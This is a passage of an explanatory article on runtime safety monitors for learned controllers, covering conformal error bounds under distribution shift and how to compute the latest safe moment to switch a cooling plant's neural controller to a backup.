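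The guarantee is an average over many excursions, so it can hold for 90% of them and still fail for most of the rare ones caused by, say, a broken fan. It also applies to only one forecast per excursion, and a monitor that makes a new forecast every minute has many chances to be wrong. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports separate results for calibration at a random time and calibration over a whole episode, both at the 90% level. Calibration over a whole episode is the relevant kind when an operator could decide at any minute whether to act.

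### When conditions change

The bound assumes that the next run comes from the same conditions as the past ones. If the owner calibrates the monitor in winter, its errors may be larger in summer. Zhao and colleagues add a margin for such changes. They measure the change by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between any event's probability before and after the change. Without this margin, an 80% guarantee drops to 80% minus ε. To restore it, the bound has to cover about 80% plus ε of the past errors.

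They tested this on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay at least 60 feet high. A network predicted the last 5 of 105 time steps. The noise added to the height had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the 2,000 calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. They set ε to 0.142. The ordinary bound would be the 1,601st smallest error, and the enlarged bound is about the 1,885th. They repeated the experiment 50 times with 100 test runs each, and only the enlarged bound reached the intended 80% coverage.

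Even with the correction, no finite bound can guarantee 90% when ε is 0.142, because up to 14.2% of the new runs might behave in ways that the old ones never did. The owner also has to know ε. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its exact value is often unknown in advance, and if the owner guesses it, the guarantee depends on how accurate the guess is.

In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small amount of data from the new conditions instead. They estimate how much more or less common each kind of run has become and weight the calibration runs accordingly. They aim to learn STL formulas from data, but the plant's owner could weight past excursions the same way, for example by giving those from hot days more weight in summer. This works only if the old data contain some hot days.

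### The latest moment to switch

When a recovery is going badly, the monitor can transfer control to a simpler backup controller, but it must do so while the backup can still meet the deadline. Reachability analysis can find when to transfer control by computing a backward reachable set, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, defines as one computed backwards in time from a target set. For a backup controller, the target is the safe range at the deadline, and the backward reachable set contains the states from which the backup can still reach it.

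The cooling plant's backup cools the room by at least 1 °C a minute, so the limit with L minutes left is 27 + L °C if switching is instant and the readings are exact and continuous.

In practice, the monitor reads the temperature once a minute, the reading may be half a degree too low, and the room may warm by another half a degree before the next reading. If the monitor waits for one more reading, the room could then be 1 °C hotter than the present reading T, with L − 1 minutes left. The backup can still succeed if

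T + 1 − 27 ≤ L − 1

so the learned controller may continue only if T is at most 25 + L. If the backup also takes a minute to start, during which the room warms by another half a degree, the limit falls to 23.5 + L.

| Minutes left | Limit with instant, exact switching | Limit with one reading a minute | Limit with a one-minute start as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 °C | 35 °C | 33.5 °C |
| 5 | 32 °C | 30 °C | 28.5 °C |
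| 3 | 30 °C | 28 °C | 26.5 °C |

If the readings stay at 29 °C, the monitor has to switch at minute 8 in the ideal case, at minute 7 with one reading a minute, and at minute 5 if the backup also needs a minute to start. In the last case, the backup has to be in charge whenever the plant is still out of range with three minutes left.

This guarantee requires a proof only about the backup, which can be much simpler than the neural network. The plant returns in time whatever the network does, as long as the room warms no faster than assumed and the backup works. However, the network and the backup must not share a weakness. A false temperature reading or a power cut could disable both.

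The holding time also restricts when the learned controller may take over again. If it regains control as soon as the room reaches 27 °C, it could push the temperature out of range a minute later, and the recovery would fail. With one reading a minute and a backup that starts at once, the learned controller can safely be in control during the 30 minutes only while the reading is 26 °C or lower.

Few machines have limits as simple as 25 + L. For a drone, a program would have to calculate the set of recoverable states in advance or check the backup from the current state during flight. A set calculated in advance must be an under-approximation, because a wrongly included state would let the monitor wait too long. A check during flight has to finish before the next decision. CORA's proof for the quadrotor took 33 seconds to cover 5 seconds of flight, far too long for a controller that acts ten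 times a second.

Conformal forecasts can trigger an earlier switch to the backup controller, which may shorten the excursion, but they should not delay the switch past the latest safe moment. After that moment the backup may be unable to help, and even if the learned controller has at least a 90% chance of recovering by itself, there is up to a 10% chance that it will not.

Switching also affects the monitor's data, because once the backup takes over, nobody can observe whether the learned controller would have recovered. If the owner recalibrates the monitor using only the excursions without a switch, the sample leaves out those that looked worst, and the new error bound may be too small. Simulations in which the learned controller keeps control to the end can supply the missing cases, provided that the simulator is accurate for bad excursions too.
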